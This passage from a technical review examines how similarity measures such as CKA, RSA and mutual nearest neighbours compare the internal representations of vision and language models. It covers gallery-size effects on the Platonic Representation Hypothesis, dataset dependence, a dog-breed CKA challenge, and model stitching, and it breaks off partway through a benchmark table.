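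In the late layers, the average score between models of different families was 0.78, compared with 0.002 after shuffling the words. Ordinary activations gave 0.76. Width cannot explain these scores, because debiasing removes its effect. A search for the best layers cannot explain them either, because Murphy and Brostow compared layers at the same relative depth. Similarity rose with model size up to about one billion parameters and then levelled off, which is another reason to consider how high global similarity is separately from whether it is still growing.

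They also tested whether the shared geometry is good enough to use. They fitted a rotation from one language model's word directions to another's, and applied it to words they had left out. Adding a rotated direction to the second model's activations pushed its output towards the intended word, with 92% of the effect of the best unrestricted linear map. A rotation can't stretch or shear, so this would not work unless the angles between words were similar in the two models. They also used rotations to map word directions from language models into image classifiers that had not been trained on text. Adding these directions raised the score of the matching class above almost all others.

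These results concern directions for single words and classes, whereas the dispute is about whole pictures and their captions. Language models also learn from much of the same text, so high similarity between them is less surprising than similarity between text and images. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that separately trained vision and language models remain far less alike than models that process the same kind of input. The finding that networks match much more closely in neighbours than in distances therefore applies to pictures and captions, and may not hold for two language models.

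## Whether shared neighbours mean fine or only coarse agreement

After calibration, vision and language models still share more nearest neighbours as the language models improve. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev, Ginosar and Efros argue that this trend is weak evidence that the models agree on close relations, because comparing ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs tests only broad subject matter. On their account, the two kinds of model agree on subject matter but organise the detail differently. They describe the models as having overlapping *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the perceptual worlds that different animals live in.

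Efros had already told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, while most data has features that are hard to translate. Phillip Isola, the senior author of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, told the magazine that the similarities between models explain more than their differences.

### Why ten neighbours among 1,024 is a coarse test

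Ten neighbours are about 1% of a gallery of 1,024 pictures, and the same share of a million pictures would be 10,000. If a small gallery contains only a few cars, a vision model and a language model may both place them among the neighbours of a given car because nothing closer is available. In a larger gallery, the vision model's nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose and the language model's can be a caption that names the same make, so the models no longer agree even though each neighbour is a closer match.

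Koepke and colleagues measured how much closer the nearest neighbour gets as the number of inputs grows. With 1,024 inputs, the average cosine between a picture and its nearest neighbour was 0.80 in the vision model DINOv2, and the average for captions was 0.50 in the language model OpenLLaMA. With a million inputs, the averages were 0.91 and 0.76. The distance between two vectors of length 1 is $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos}$, so having about a thousand times as many inputs brings the nearest neighbour roughly a third closer in both models.

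The ratio $k/n$ matters more than $k$ itself. Let $q = k/n$, and suppose the gallery is a random sample from a large population. An input's $k$ nearest neighbours in the vision model then come from a region $A_i$ that holds about a share $q$ of the population, and its neighbours in the language model come from a region $B_i$ of the same share. Mutual kNN is therefore approximately the average of

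$$\frac{P(A_i \cap B_i)}{q},$$

which depends on $q$ but not on $n$. If a researcher keeps $k = 10$ and enlarges the gallery, the regions shrink and the test becomes finer. If $k$ grows with the gallery, the test stays the same.

### Enlarging the gallery to 15 million

Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries and searched for their neighbours in larger galleries of up to a million pairs from Wikipedia and 15 million from LAION, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. They first removed near-duplicate pictures and exact duplicate captions.

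| Gallery | Mutual kNN, $k=10$ | Mutual kNN, $k=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

With $k = n/100$, the score stayed stable as the gallery grew, as the formula predicts. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* confirms this for smaller galleries of 102, 512 and 1,024 inputs, with $k$ set to 1, 5 and 10 respectively.

The scores at fixed $k$ also fell with larger models, with other families of vision and language models, and when Koepke and colleagues chose the best layers again at each gallery size up to a million, so a poor choice of models or layers does not explain the fall. Short captions are not the main cause either. When the researchers had Gemini write new captions averaging 478 words for the million Wikipedia pictures, the scores were higher throughout but still fell as the gallery grew. The scores also fell as galleries of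 captioned videos or sound recordings grew to as many as 100,000 items.

Some fall in the score is inevitable for any two representations that differ, because the gaps between successive neighbours shrink as the gallery fills up. A comparison with pairs of models that process the same kind of input is more informative. At $k = 1$, the score between two sizes of OpenLLaMA stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 across gallery sizes, and the score between two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. Same-modality scores fell at most twofold, while the score between pictures and captions fell about fiftyfold.

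This contrast is the best evidence for the coarse reading, but the same-modality pairs have two advantages. The models in each pair are two sizes of one model, with much the same training. DINOv2 and the image half of CLIP, which were trained with different recipes, agreed less, though their score was also far more stable than the one between pictures and captions. The two models in each pair also receive the same pixels or words, whereas a caption leaves out part of the picture. Giving each language model a different caption of the same picture would provide a fairer ceiling for language models.

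*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* also reports scores for models trained to match pictures and captions. With 1,024 pairs and $k = 10$, CLIP's picture and caption vectors scored only 0.32 on COCO, a set of photographs with short captions, and 0.29 on DOCCI, whose captions are long and detailed. The best separately trained models scored slightly higher. A newer jointly trained model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding, reached 0.41 and 0.45, and pairs of models of the same kind reached about 0.5. By this standard, a score of 0.3 between separately trained models is respectable. But these results still count the nearest 1% of the gallery as neighbours. Comparing CLIP's picture and caption vectors in a gallery of millions would show how much of the fall in score is unavoidable.

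### How far above chance the agreement is

One can object that 0.008 is small only in absolute terms, since two random lists of ten from 15 million inputs would almost never overlap. Koepke and colleagues put the agreement at about 800 times chance, but they divide the score for 15 million inputs by the chance level for one million. With the correct chance level, $10/15{,}000{,}000$, the ratio is about 12,000, compared with 14 in the original gallery.

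They answer that identical representations agree at every scale, so an overlap of about 1% indicates partial, coarse agreement, however unlikely it is by chance. They are right about convergence, because the largest possible ratio to chance is $n/k$, which grows from about 100 to 1.5 million. The ratio can therefore rise without the two models getting closer to a perfect match.

But the ratio is evidence against the claim that the agreement is only coarse. In the earlier example of ten categories, two models that agreed only on the categories scored ten times chance. In general, if each group holds a share $c$ of the gallery and $k$ is smaller than a group, such models score about $1/c$ times chance. Groups of 1% would give at most 100 times chance, or a score of 0.00007 in the largest gallery. To reach 12,000 times chance, the models would have to agree on groups of about 1,250 inputs out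 of 15 million.

Real groups vary in size, and a few inputs with very close matches could produce most of this average. A score of 0.008 amounts to about 82 shared neighbours across all 1,024 queries, and the score of 0.001 at $k = 1$ to about one query. Koepke and colleagues examined examples of matching nearest neighbours in the large galleries, and most were near-duplicates their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently. If the 82 are mostly of this kind, the objection is weak. Near-duplicates would also help keep the same-modality scores high, because two vision models will both rank a copy first. Scores for individual queries, with the duplicates removed by hand, would largely settle whether a few near-duplicates produce these results.

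### Several captions for one picture

The Wikipedia test gives each picture one caption, but elsewhere many captions fit one picture and many pictures fit one caption. To test how this affects the score, Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with 12 generated pictures for each text prompt and 11 generated captions for each real picture. They added the extra items to the gallery one at a time.

| | Mutual kNN, $k=10$ | CKA | RSA |
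|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 pictures per caption | 0.119 → 0.012 | 0.63 to 0.66 | 0.56 to 0.59 |
| 1 to 11 captions per picture | 0.110 → 0.008 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.37 to 0.40 |

Mutual kNN fell by about 90%, while CKA and RSA hardly changed. Most of the fall comes from how mutual kNN counts neighbours. When a caption has 12 pictures, each picture has 11 others that show the same thing, and these can fill all ten places in its list of nearest neighbours. The caption appears only once in the text gallery, so its own neighbours must be captions of pictures outside this set. When the 11 pictures do fill the list, the two lists cannot overlap, even if the models organise the subject matter identically.

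Koepke and colleagues therefore treat this as a limitation of the test. They also tried including every item within a fixed radius and merging items from the same source before comparing the lists, and the score stayed stable. The problem also occurs outside generated data. In the English Wikipedia collection, 24.6% of pictures have more than one caption and 7.1% of captions have more than one picture, and mutual kNN also fell when the researchers added the extra items.

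Extra captions have the opposite effect when averaged into one vector. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) averaged the caption vectors for each of 1,000 COCO photographs and measured how well a linear regression predicts one model's vectors from the other's. Predictions of caption vectors from pictures improved with up to about ten captions per picture. Averaging several generated pictures of one caption also helped, up to about seven. Neither helped when the researchers shuffled the pairs, so the gain depends on matching captions to the right pictures. *Dynamic Reflections* (2025) reports much better alignment between videos and text when each video has ten captions instead of one. Averaging probably compensates for what each caption omits, which is further evidence that the captions lower the score in the original test.

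He and colleagues also claim that the agreement extends to fine distinctions. They used pairs of pictures generated from the same prompt, with people's judgements of which they preferred. In every pair of models, the link between prompts and pictures was stronger for the preferred pictures. But people probably prefer pictures that show what the prompt asked for, so the result shows that the agreement depends on how well a picture fits its text, which is different from two models ranking close neighbours alike.

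### Do newer language models follow the trend?

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether newer language models continue the original trend, using the same 1,024 pairs. They fitted a straight line to the 19 language models of the original study, predicting mutual kNN with DINOv2 from a benchmark score, and then applied the line to 36 more recent models. The measure of success was

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2},$$

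where $a_i$ is a recent model's alignment, $\hat a_i$ the value on the old line and $\bar a$ the recent models' average. A negative value means that the line predicts worse than the average does.

| Benchmark | $R^2$, original models | $R^2$, recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 |
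| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.34 | −1.75 |

On the last four benchmarks, models that beat the strongest of the original models were no more similar to DINOv2. This plateau appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2. Calibrated RSA and CKA also did not continue their earlier trends on any of the six benchmarks, although CKA had shown little trend to begin with.

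Many recent models have had further training after learning to predict text, for example to follow instructions. Koepke and colleagues argue that this training is not why the line fails, because the line also fails for recent models without it. That is fair, but the fit was worse on all six benchmarks for models with further training, so the training may have contributed.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* reports that the trend returns when the captions are good. It compares 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer vision model. The correlation between MMLU accuracy and mutual kNN was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on DOCCI's detailed ones. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length, so length alone does not explain the difference. With ARC in place of MMLU, the correlation on DOCCI was 0.73. With GSM8K there was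 no significant correlation, perhaps because arithmetic has little to do with what pictures show.

Both results can be right. The 21 models range from the early BLOOMZ family to recent ones, and a correlation across all of them can be high even if the best models have stopped improving. Koepke and colleagues applied a harder test by asking whether the earlier trend predicts the newest models. Measuring the correlation on DOCCI among only the strongest models would address the disagreement directly.

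### Categories and detail in ImageNet

Koepke and colleagues used the ImageNet validation set, whose photographs have class labels, to find out what vision and language models do share. They used Gemini to write captions of different lengths for each photograph. They compared DINOv2 with 12 language models and used the similarity between pairs of vision models as a ceiling.

CKA between pictures and captions reached 83 to 92% of the vision ceiling, but RSA with Spearman's correlation reached only 51 to 58%. Longer captions increased agreement up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, then made little difference. Pairs of language models agreed closely at every caption length. Koepke and colleagues conclude that missing information cannot explain the remaining gap, and that vision and language models organise the same details differently.

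The gap between CKA and RSA comes from how CKA weights directions by their variance. The researchers kept only the few directions with the most variance in each model and recomputed both scores. RSA was highest, at 0.75, with three directions, and fell to 0.55 when they restored the rest. CKA fell by only 0.01, because the top three directions account for 80% of its weight, although they account for less than a third of the variance in either model. RSA between two vision models or two language models fell by at most 0.02. The remaining directions are therefore not just noise, since they are similar across models of the same kind.

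This supports the view that pictures and captions share a few broad distinctions, but neighbour agreement seems to need more than three directions. On the Wikipedia pairs, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* found that about 100 dimensions were enough to preserve most of the mutual kNN score, but very strong compression destroyed it. Shared neighbours therefore reflect more than the broadest distinctions, even at the 1% level.

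The results by class also support the coarse reading less clearly than Koepke and colleagues suggest. They computed RSA separately within each class, which tests the order of similarities among, say, photographs of one breed of dog. Within-class RSA reached 77 to 85% of the vision ceiling, compared with 51 to 58% for all photographs together. When they averaged each class into a single vector and compared the classes, RSA was 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models.

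The overall ordering is furthest from its ceiling. If the models agreed on categories and differed only in the detail within them, the within-class score should have been furthest instead. The overall ordering has very little to do with detail within a class, because with 15 photographs from each of 1,000 classes, fewer than one pair in a thousand comes from the same class. Its low score mostly means that the models disagree about how similar individual photographs from different classes are, such as whether a particular dog is closer to a particular sofa or a particular bicycle. One can doubt how much such disagreements matter, as Huh and colleagues did when they set CKA aside.

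Even a 500-word caption can omit the texture or exact pose that a vision model encodes, and averaging the vectors of all its words can blur the details it includes. The plateau at 250 words shows that longer captions of this kind stop helping, but it doesn't prove that the language model has all the information the vision model has.

Better captions also raise the global scores on the original Wikipedia pictures. As Gemini's captions grew longer, RSA rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82. The original captions gave lower scores than any of Gemini's. Gröger et al. calibrated scores computed from the original captions, so their results probably understate how much global structure the models share. You et al. used the same captions, so the same caution applies to their distance scores.

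### Near and distant pairs in language models

Most of this evidence compares pictures with text, where the inputs differ. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) examines 16 language models given the same sentences. The models range from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The paper's measure, neighbourhood-weighted RSA, gives more weight to nearby pairs of inputs, so one formula covers both local and global agreement.

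The method ranks all pairs of inputs by distance in each model. Let $u_{ij}$ be the rank of the pair $i,j$ in model A and $v_{ij}$ its rank in model B. Given weights $W_{ij}$, the score is the weighted correlation between the ranks:

$$\frac{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,(u_{ij}-\bar u)(v_{ij}-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,(u_{ij}-\bar u)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,(v_{ij}-\bar v)^2}},$$

where $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ are the weighted averages of the ranks. In the simplest version, a pair has weight 1 if either input is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours in either model, and 0 otherwise. When $k$ covers every input, the score is ordinary RSA with Spearman's correlation.

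Wu and Khosla first tried the score on two simulations with 20 points in five classes. In the first, the two representations arrange the points within each class the same way but put the classes in different places. The score is 1.00 for $k$ up to 3 and 0.14 over all pairs. In the second, the classes stay in place and the points within each class swap positions. The score is −0.16 at $k = 1$ and 0.93 over all pairs.

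For the real models, Wu and Khosla used two sets of 10,000 sentences from the web. Agreement over all pairs averaged about 0.53. It was about 0.31 with neighbourhoods of 20% of the sentences, and only about 0.10 with neighbourhoods of 0.5%, or 50 neighbours. They conclude that language models share a broad layout but agree much less about sentences that are close together.

The drop from 0.53 to 0.10 exaggerates the difference, because the two scores have different chance baselines. Rescale the ranks to run from 0 to 1 and take two unrelated models with small neighbourhoods. Half of the selected pairs are close in A, so $u$ is near 0 and $v$ can be anything, and for the other half it is the reverse. Both averages are then $\tfrac14$, the average product is about 0, and each variance is $\tfrac16 - \tfrac1{16} = \tfrac5{48}$. The correlation is

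$$\frac{0 - \tfrac1{16}}{\tfrac5{48}} = -0.6 .$$

A score of 0.10 is therefore well above what unrelated models would give. The same effect makes the local score in the second simulation negative rather than zero.

Wu and Khosla also used a graded version with weights $W_{ij} = e^{-(D^A_{ij}+D^B_{ij})/2\tau}$, where $D^A$ and $D^B$ are the distances and a small $\tau$ favours close pairs. This weight is a product of one factor for each model, so it does not create a correlation between unrelated models. The graded version gave the same pattern, which supports their conclusion. Part of the decline is still expected, because correlations usually weaken when the values span a narrower range.

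The result is also hard to reconcile with the high same-modality ceilings. Koepke and colleagues found that six language models agreed at 0.94 to 0.98 on the order of similarities within ImageNet classes. They used only modern models and long captions, and searched for the best pair of layers. Wu and Khosla included much older models, used short texts, and always used the second-to-last layer. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* found that final layers never gave the highest agreement and were sometimes far below it. How finely two language models agree may depend heavily on the choice of models, texts and layers.

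### Matched sentences and changes of meaning

Wu and Khosla also defined closeness by language instead of distance. They had a language model write 150 sentences of each of five types. For each sentence, the model also wrote 50 companions that shared one property with it. Wu and Khosla computed ordinary RSA within each group of companions and compared it with RSA across the 150 original sentences.

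| Sentences compared | RSA |
|---|---|
| Original sentences | 0.48 |
| Same task or answer | 0.52 |
| Same meaning | 0.50 |
| Same context | 0.46 |
| Same relation, different people or things | 0.44 |
| Same grammatical form, different words | 0.33 |

Agreement within a group was about as high as agreement across unrelated sentences, except in the grammatical groups. So the models do not agree merely because they separate broad topics such as cooking and football. This is consistent with the low local score because, as Wu and Khosla point out, sentences that share a property need not be close together in a model. It is less clear what the models agree about, since fifty sentences with the same meaning still differ in length and vocabulary, and those differences could produce much of the 0.50.

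To find out which properties matter, Wu and Khosla changed the sentences for only one model. Their counterfactual RSA correlates model A's distances between the original sentences with model B's distances between each original sentence $x_i$ and the changed version of every other sentence $x_j$. If the changed sentences lie near their originals in B's representation space, the score barely changes.

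Changing negation, for example from "somebody rides the bicycle" to "nobody rides the bicycle", lowered RSA from 0.43 to 0.18. Reversing who advised whom, rearranging an embedded clause or swapping the order of two sentences made almost no difference. RSA between models can therefore be high on a set of sentences without reflecting who did what to whom. Rewording a sentence lowered RSA only from 0.47 to 0.44, but scrambling its words lowered it to 0.22, so the agreement depends on more than vocabulary.

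When both models read the same lists of invented words, RSA was still 0.31, so shared geometry does not always reflect shared meaning. Spelling and length probably account for some of the similarity, and they would also contribute to the scores for ordinary sentences.

### The level of agreement and its growth

Wu and Khosla's finding that global agreement is higher than local agreement is compatible with the calibrated results of Gröger and colleagues, in which the local trend survived and the global one mostly did not. Wu and Khosla compare the level of agreement at different scales for a fixed set of models, while Gröger and colleagues ask whether agreement grows as language models improve. If local agreement rose from 0.02 to 0.10 while global agreement stayed at 0.53, both would be right. Wu and Khosla themselves distinguish the level of agreement from its growth, and they did not test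 whether local or global agreement grows with capability.

Whether agreement grows as language models improve can also depend on how many neighbours are compared. In the gallery of a million Wikipedia pairs, Koepke and colleagues found that better language models no longer shared more neighbours with DINOv2 at $k = 10$. The trend returned at $k = 10{,}000$, which is again 1% of the gallery. They take this as evidence that capability improves only coarse agreement. However, all the scores at $k = 10$ are close to zero in a gallery that large, so the gaps between language models would shrink even if the better ones kept the same proportional lead. Plotting the scores on a logarithmic scale would show whether that lead has disappeared.

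## Whether a similarity score carries over to other inputs and to what networks do

Agreement between pictures and captions fell when Koepke and colleagues enlarged the gallery. A score can also change when the gallery stays the same size but its contents change, for example from street scenes to flowers. CKA, PNKA and mutual kNN all describe how two networks represent the inputs a researcher chose. A claim that two networks are alike usually also covers inputs that nobody tested, and it often implies that the networks work alike.

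### From one set of images to another

Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (*Training objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, 2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 sets of images, including ImageNet photographs, flowers, aircraft and medical scans. For each set, they computed linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of models, then correlated the scores from one set with those from another. A high correlation between flowers and medical scans, for example, means that pairs of models that are more alike than other pairs on flowers also tend to be more alike on medical scans.

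The correlation between model pairs' similarity scores on two image sets averaged 0.756 over all pairs of sets, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The ranking of model pairs therefore carries over fairly well, but the scores themselves may not, because the correlation would be the same if every score on one set were 0.3 lower. Scores varied little between image sets for model pairs with very high or very low average similarity, and varied most for those in the middle. This is partly inevitable, since a score near 0 or 1 has little room to move in one direction, but it still means that a mid-range CKA on one set is a poor predictor of CKA on another.

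The models' training objective affected consistency most, model size less, and architecture hardly at all. Relative similarities among self-supervised models, which learn from pictures without labels or captions, carried over best, even though the caption-trained models were the most alike. Similarities between caption-trained and label-trained models carried over worst.

Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions teach a model particular categories, and that the resulting features work less predictably on images outside those categories. Another explanation they offer is that the layer they used for self-supervised models may be further from the model's final task. The effect of the objective is also hard to separate from that of the training data, because the caption-trained models were the only ones trained on the very largest datasets, and none of them had trained on ImageNet.

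The Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts that better models have more similar representations, but the strength of this link also depends on the dataset. On image sets with a single subject, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations. On ImageNet the link was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had low CKA. On specialised sets such as medical scans there was little or no link.

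Neighbour overlap also depends on the inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* compares language models with text embedding models on common English words, and finds more shared neighbours for more frequent words. Agreement fell roughly linearly with $1/\sqrt f$, where $f$ is a word's frequency. The error of an average shrinks with the number of samples in the same way, so the result fits the idea that each model has a noisier estimate of a rare word. Language models also tend to split rare words into several pieces, which could contribute. So the same models will score higher on a list of common words than on a list of rare ones. A pointwise measure has an advantage here, because one can plot each word's score against its frequency.

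### The dog-breed test

Re-Align (2026), a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, ran a challenge about what raises and lowers CKA. Entrants could pick the 20 most similar vision models from a list of 141, or pick 1,000 images on which the models differed most. Re-Align received seven submissions and accepted five reports after a light review. *Dogs aren’t Cars* describes the winning entries for both tasks and argues that CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual images.

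The algebra is in Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*. Write a network's representation as $X = M + W$, where each row of $M$ is the mean vector of that image's class and each row of $W$ is the image's deviation from it. The centered kernel matrix is then

$$\tilde K = H\big(MM^\top + MW^\top + WM^\top + WW^\top\big)H .$$

If the images come from several well-separated classes, the first term dominates. If they all come from one class, every row of $M$ is the same, so centering removes $M$ and leaves only $HWW^\top H$.

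An invented case shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose ten equally spaced classes account for half of the variance, and the deviations within classes are spread evenly over 100 other directions. Two networks share the class means exactly, but their deviations are unrelated. The class differences occupy only nine directions, so with plenty of images

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1/9}{1/9 + 1/100} = 0.92 .$$

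With images from one class, CKA would be zero. Scoring each image separately does not help, because nearly every image in the mixed set would also have a PNKA score of about 0.92.

The winning entry used only pictures of dogs and their wild relatives, and brought the mean CKA down to 0.446. The 72nd-place entry, the last shown on the leaderboard, had a mean CKA of 0.607. The team's search for suitable pictures also lowered the winning score. The team started with 6,250 dog pictures and used 25 of the vision models in a long search for the 1,000 that lowered CKA most. It did not report the score for 1,000 random dog pictures or for an equally thorough search through mixed pictures, so it is unclear how much the restriction to dogs contributed.

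*Dogs aren't Cars* also goes too far when it says the restriction removes the categorical signal entirely. The pictures came from 125 ImageNet classes, 118 of them dog breeds, and ImageNet classifiers learn to tell these classes apart, so $M$ still varies from breed to breed. The restriction does remove the difference between dogs and cars, which is enough to support the general warning about CKA on mixed images.

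Re-Align's *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph* reports that in the other part of the challenge, the team's search chose mostly small convolutional networks, although the team had expected Vision Transformers to be the most alike. The chosen set reached a mean CKA of 0.759, compared with 0.556 for the organisers' baseline. A set of only Vision Transformers did much worse in the team's own trials, so the team never submitted it. The report attributes the result to small networks having too little capacity to develop their own ways of representing images, so they end up with the same solution.

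If the capacity explanation is right, high CKA can indicate limited ability, the opposite of what the Platonic Representation Hypothesis would suggest. However, the search picked the highest-scoring models and did not vary capacity alone. The winning set also included VGG-11, an older network with about 133 million parameters, more than a standard Vision Transformer has. A rival entry, Re-Align's *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment*, reached 0.729 and attributed the result to shared architecture instead. Comparing small and large versions of the same design would better test the capacity explanation.

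A poor choice of images can also make networks that work differently look alike. Dujmovic et al. (2024), in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, obtained high RSA scores between systems that classify objects in qualitatively different ways. For example, if every dog in an image set stands on grass and every fish swims in water, a network that recognises animals and a network that recognises backgrounds will produce much the same table of similarities. Telling the two networks apart would require pictures that break this pattern, such as a dog in water.

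### Deleting information until a measure notices

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposed judging similarity measures much as doctors judge a diagnostic test. A measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do, and not to other changes.

Like Kornblith and colleagues, they first checked whether a measure gives a small distance between corresponding layers in copies of a network that differ only in their starting weights. They used BERT, a language model with 12 layers. PWCCA, a variant of CCA, failed this test because it gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two copies than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy. CKA did well, and Procrustes distance did better than PWCCA but worse than CKA.

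Next they deleted one layer's principal directions one by one, starting with those of lowest variance. At each stage, they trained a linear classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted a change as detected once the measure put the reduced layer further from the original than two training runs typically are from each other. With nothing deleted from the last layer, the classifier was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

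| Measure | Directions deleted before detection | Accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA therefore missed the loss of more than half of the classifier's advantage over guessing. This follows from the way CKA weights directions by their variance. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances along the principal directions, and keep only the first $m$. Comparing the full layer with the reduced one gives

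$$\mathrm{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le m}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}, \qquad \text{Procrustes similarity} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le m}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}},$$

where the Procrustes similarity is the cosine that remains after the best rotation. In the earlier example with one direction of variance 20 and fifty of variance 1, deleting all fifty leaves CKA at 0.94 but lowers the Procrustes similarity to 0.53. PNKA is no more sensitive than CKA here. An input one standard deviation from the mean along the strong direction would still score about 0.94.

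Ding and colleagues then built a larger benchmark of 30,480 examples, which varied the layer, the starting weights and the number of deleted directions. They took the most accurate representation as a reference and tested whether representations further from it also differed more in accuracy. Procrustes distance did consistently well, as it later did in the behavioural comparison by Bo and colleagues. When Ding and colleagues used accuracy on unusual test data instead, the measures sometimes predicted the differences, but on one collection of models none did better than chance.

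This benchmark would treat two networks with the same accuracy as functionally the same, even if they made different mistakes. It also included no pointwise measure. Kolling and colleagues came closer to testing function for individual inputs when they found a link between low PNKA scores and conflicting labels.

### Raising a score directly

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to make them more similar, by a chosen measure, to recordings from monkeys' brains. As the score rose, they checked how well a classifier could read facts about the task from the adjusted numbers, such as whether the monkey was attending to colour or motion.

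A high score did not guarantee that the artificial data contained the task information. In one of the five sets of recordings, CKA came close to 1, but the classifier did worse on the artificial data than on the real recordings. There was also no fixed score that counted as good. For a single set of recordings, the score at which the artificial data held most of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. With an angular version of Procrustes distance, a score of 0.5 was enough for one set of recordings, but a score above 0.8 was necessary for another.

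CKA rises early because the adjustments first reproduce the direction with the most variance. Suppose the recordings have two directions, with variances 10 and 1. Reproducing only the first gives a CKA of $10/\sqrt{101} = 0.995$ and an angular Procrustes score of 0.81. Part of that gap comes from the angular scale, which spreads out values near 1. On the same scale, CKA would be 0.94. If the task information is in the second direction, both scores can be high even though that information is missing, and CKA is the higher of the two.

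Adjustable numbers can vary much more freely than a trained network, so these results show what is compatible with a high score but give little evidence of how often a high score misleads. Cloos and colleagues did not test neighbour overlap, and their method would not work directly on mutual kNN because the number of shared neighbours changes in jumps, which leaves no gradient to follow.

### Using one network's vectors in another

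Model stitching tests function more directly, because the later layers of one network have to work with vectors from another. Stitching has to succeed in both directions to show that two representations are functionally similar, since a richer representation can often replace a poorer one that cannot replace it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* defines two representations as functionally similar for a task only if each contains all the information about the task that the other has.

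In one example from particle physics, a large rise in CKA came with little improvement in function, as measured by stitching. *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (2026) compares two networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. CKA between them rose from 0.76 in early layers to 0.93 in later ones. Stitching the weaker network into the stronger one kept the usual measure of accuracy at about 99% of its original value at every depth, which left little room for improvement. But a stricter measure, how well the stitched network rejected unwanted jets, also rose only slightly and stayed below half of the stronger network's own result.

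A small 2026 study posted on an online forum examined a similar question in language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Its sole author had been in the field for about four weeks. Four of its five model pairs combined models from different families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia), and the fifth consisted of two sizes of Llama. The study computed debiased CKA between layers at nine depths, using 10,000 passages of text.

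The highest score for each pair from different families was between 0.18 and 0.22, compared with 0.91 for the two Llamas. None of 500 shuffles matched the scores between families, which gives $p < 0.002$. This rules out chance, but a small $p$-value does not mean that two models are similar enough for one to use the other's vectors.

One study fitted a linear map between two models' activations on general text, then used it to apply a classifier trained on one model to the other. Between two Llama models, a sports-news classifier was right 97% of the time, almost as often as one trained directly on the second model. From Gemma to Qwen, the sports-news classifier was right 71% of the time and a toxic-text classifier 64%, while a sentiment classifier did no better than chance.

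The study tested transfer on only one pair from different families, so it cannot show how transfer depends on CKA. The linear maps may also have caused some of the failure. When the newcomer fitted the map on the news data, which should have made the task easier, the sports classifier dropped to 50%. The two Llamas share a token vocabulary, which makes their match less surprising. Murphy and Brostow found a debiased CKA of 0.76 between families when they compared activations for single words, so the low CKA between families may depend on the inputs.

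Similarity scores can still help decide which layers are worth stitching. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026), in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, trained a network to predict several similarity measures, including CKA and mutual kNN, from other networks' weights. Its predictions identified useful places to stitch, although it was not trained on any stitching results. Lin and colleagues use the scores to shortlist layers, then test function by stitching them.

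### Known differences in computation

Pointwise scores do no better overall than structural ones when researchers know how the networks differ. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison, a benchmark of 24 measures on image, text and graph networks. Three of its six tests use groups of networks that were deliberately trained in different ways. Some learned from random labels, some could rely on a mark in the input that gave away the answer, and some trained on altered inputs. A good measure should score networks in the same group as more similar than networks from different groups.

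The table shows results for BERT and the image classifier ResNet-18. A value of 1 means the groups are perfectly separated. Jaccard similarity, which is closely related to mutual kNN, is the shared-neighbour score that Moschella and colleagues used for word embeddings.

| How the groups differ | BERT, CKA | BERT, Jaccard | ResNet-18, CKA | ResNet-18, Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
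| Giveaway marks | 0.38 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Altered training inputs | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

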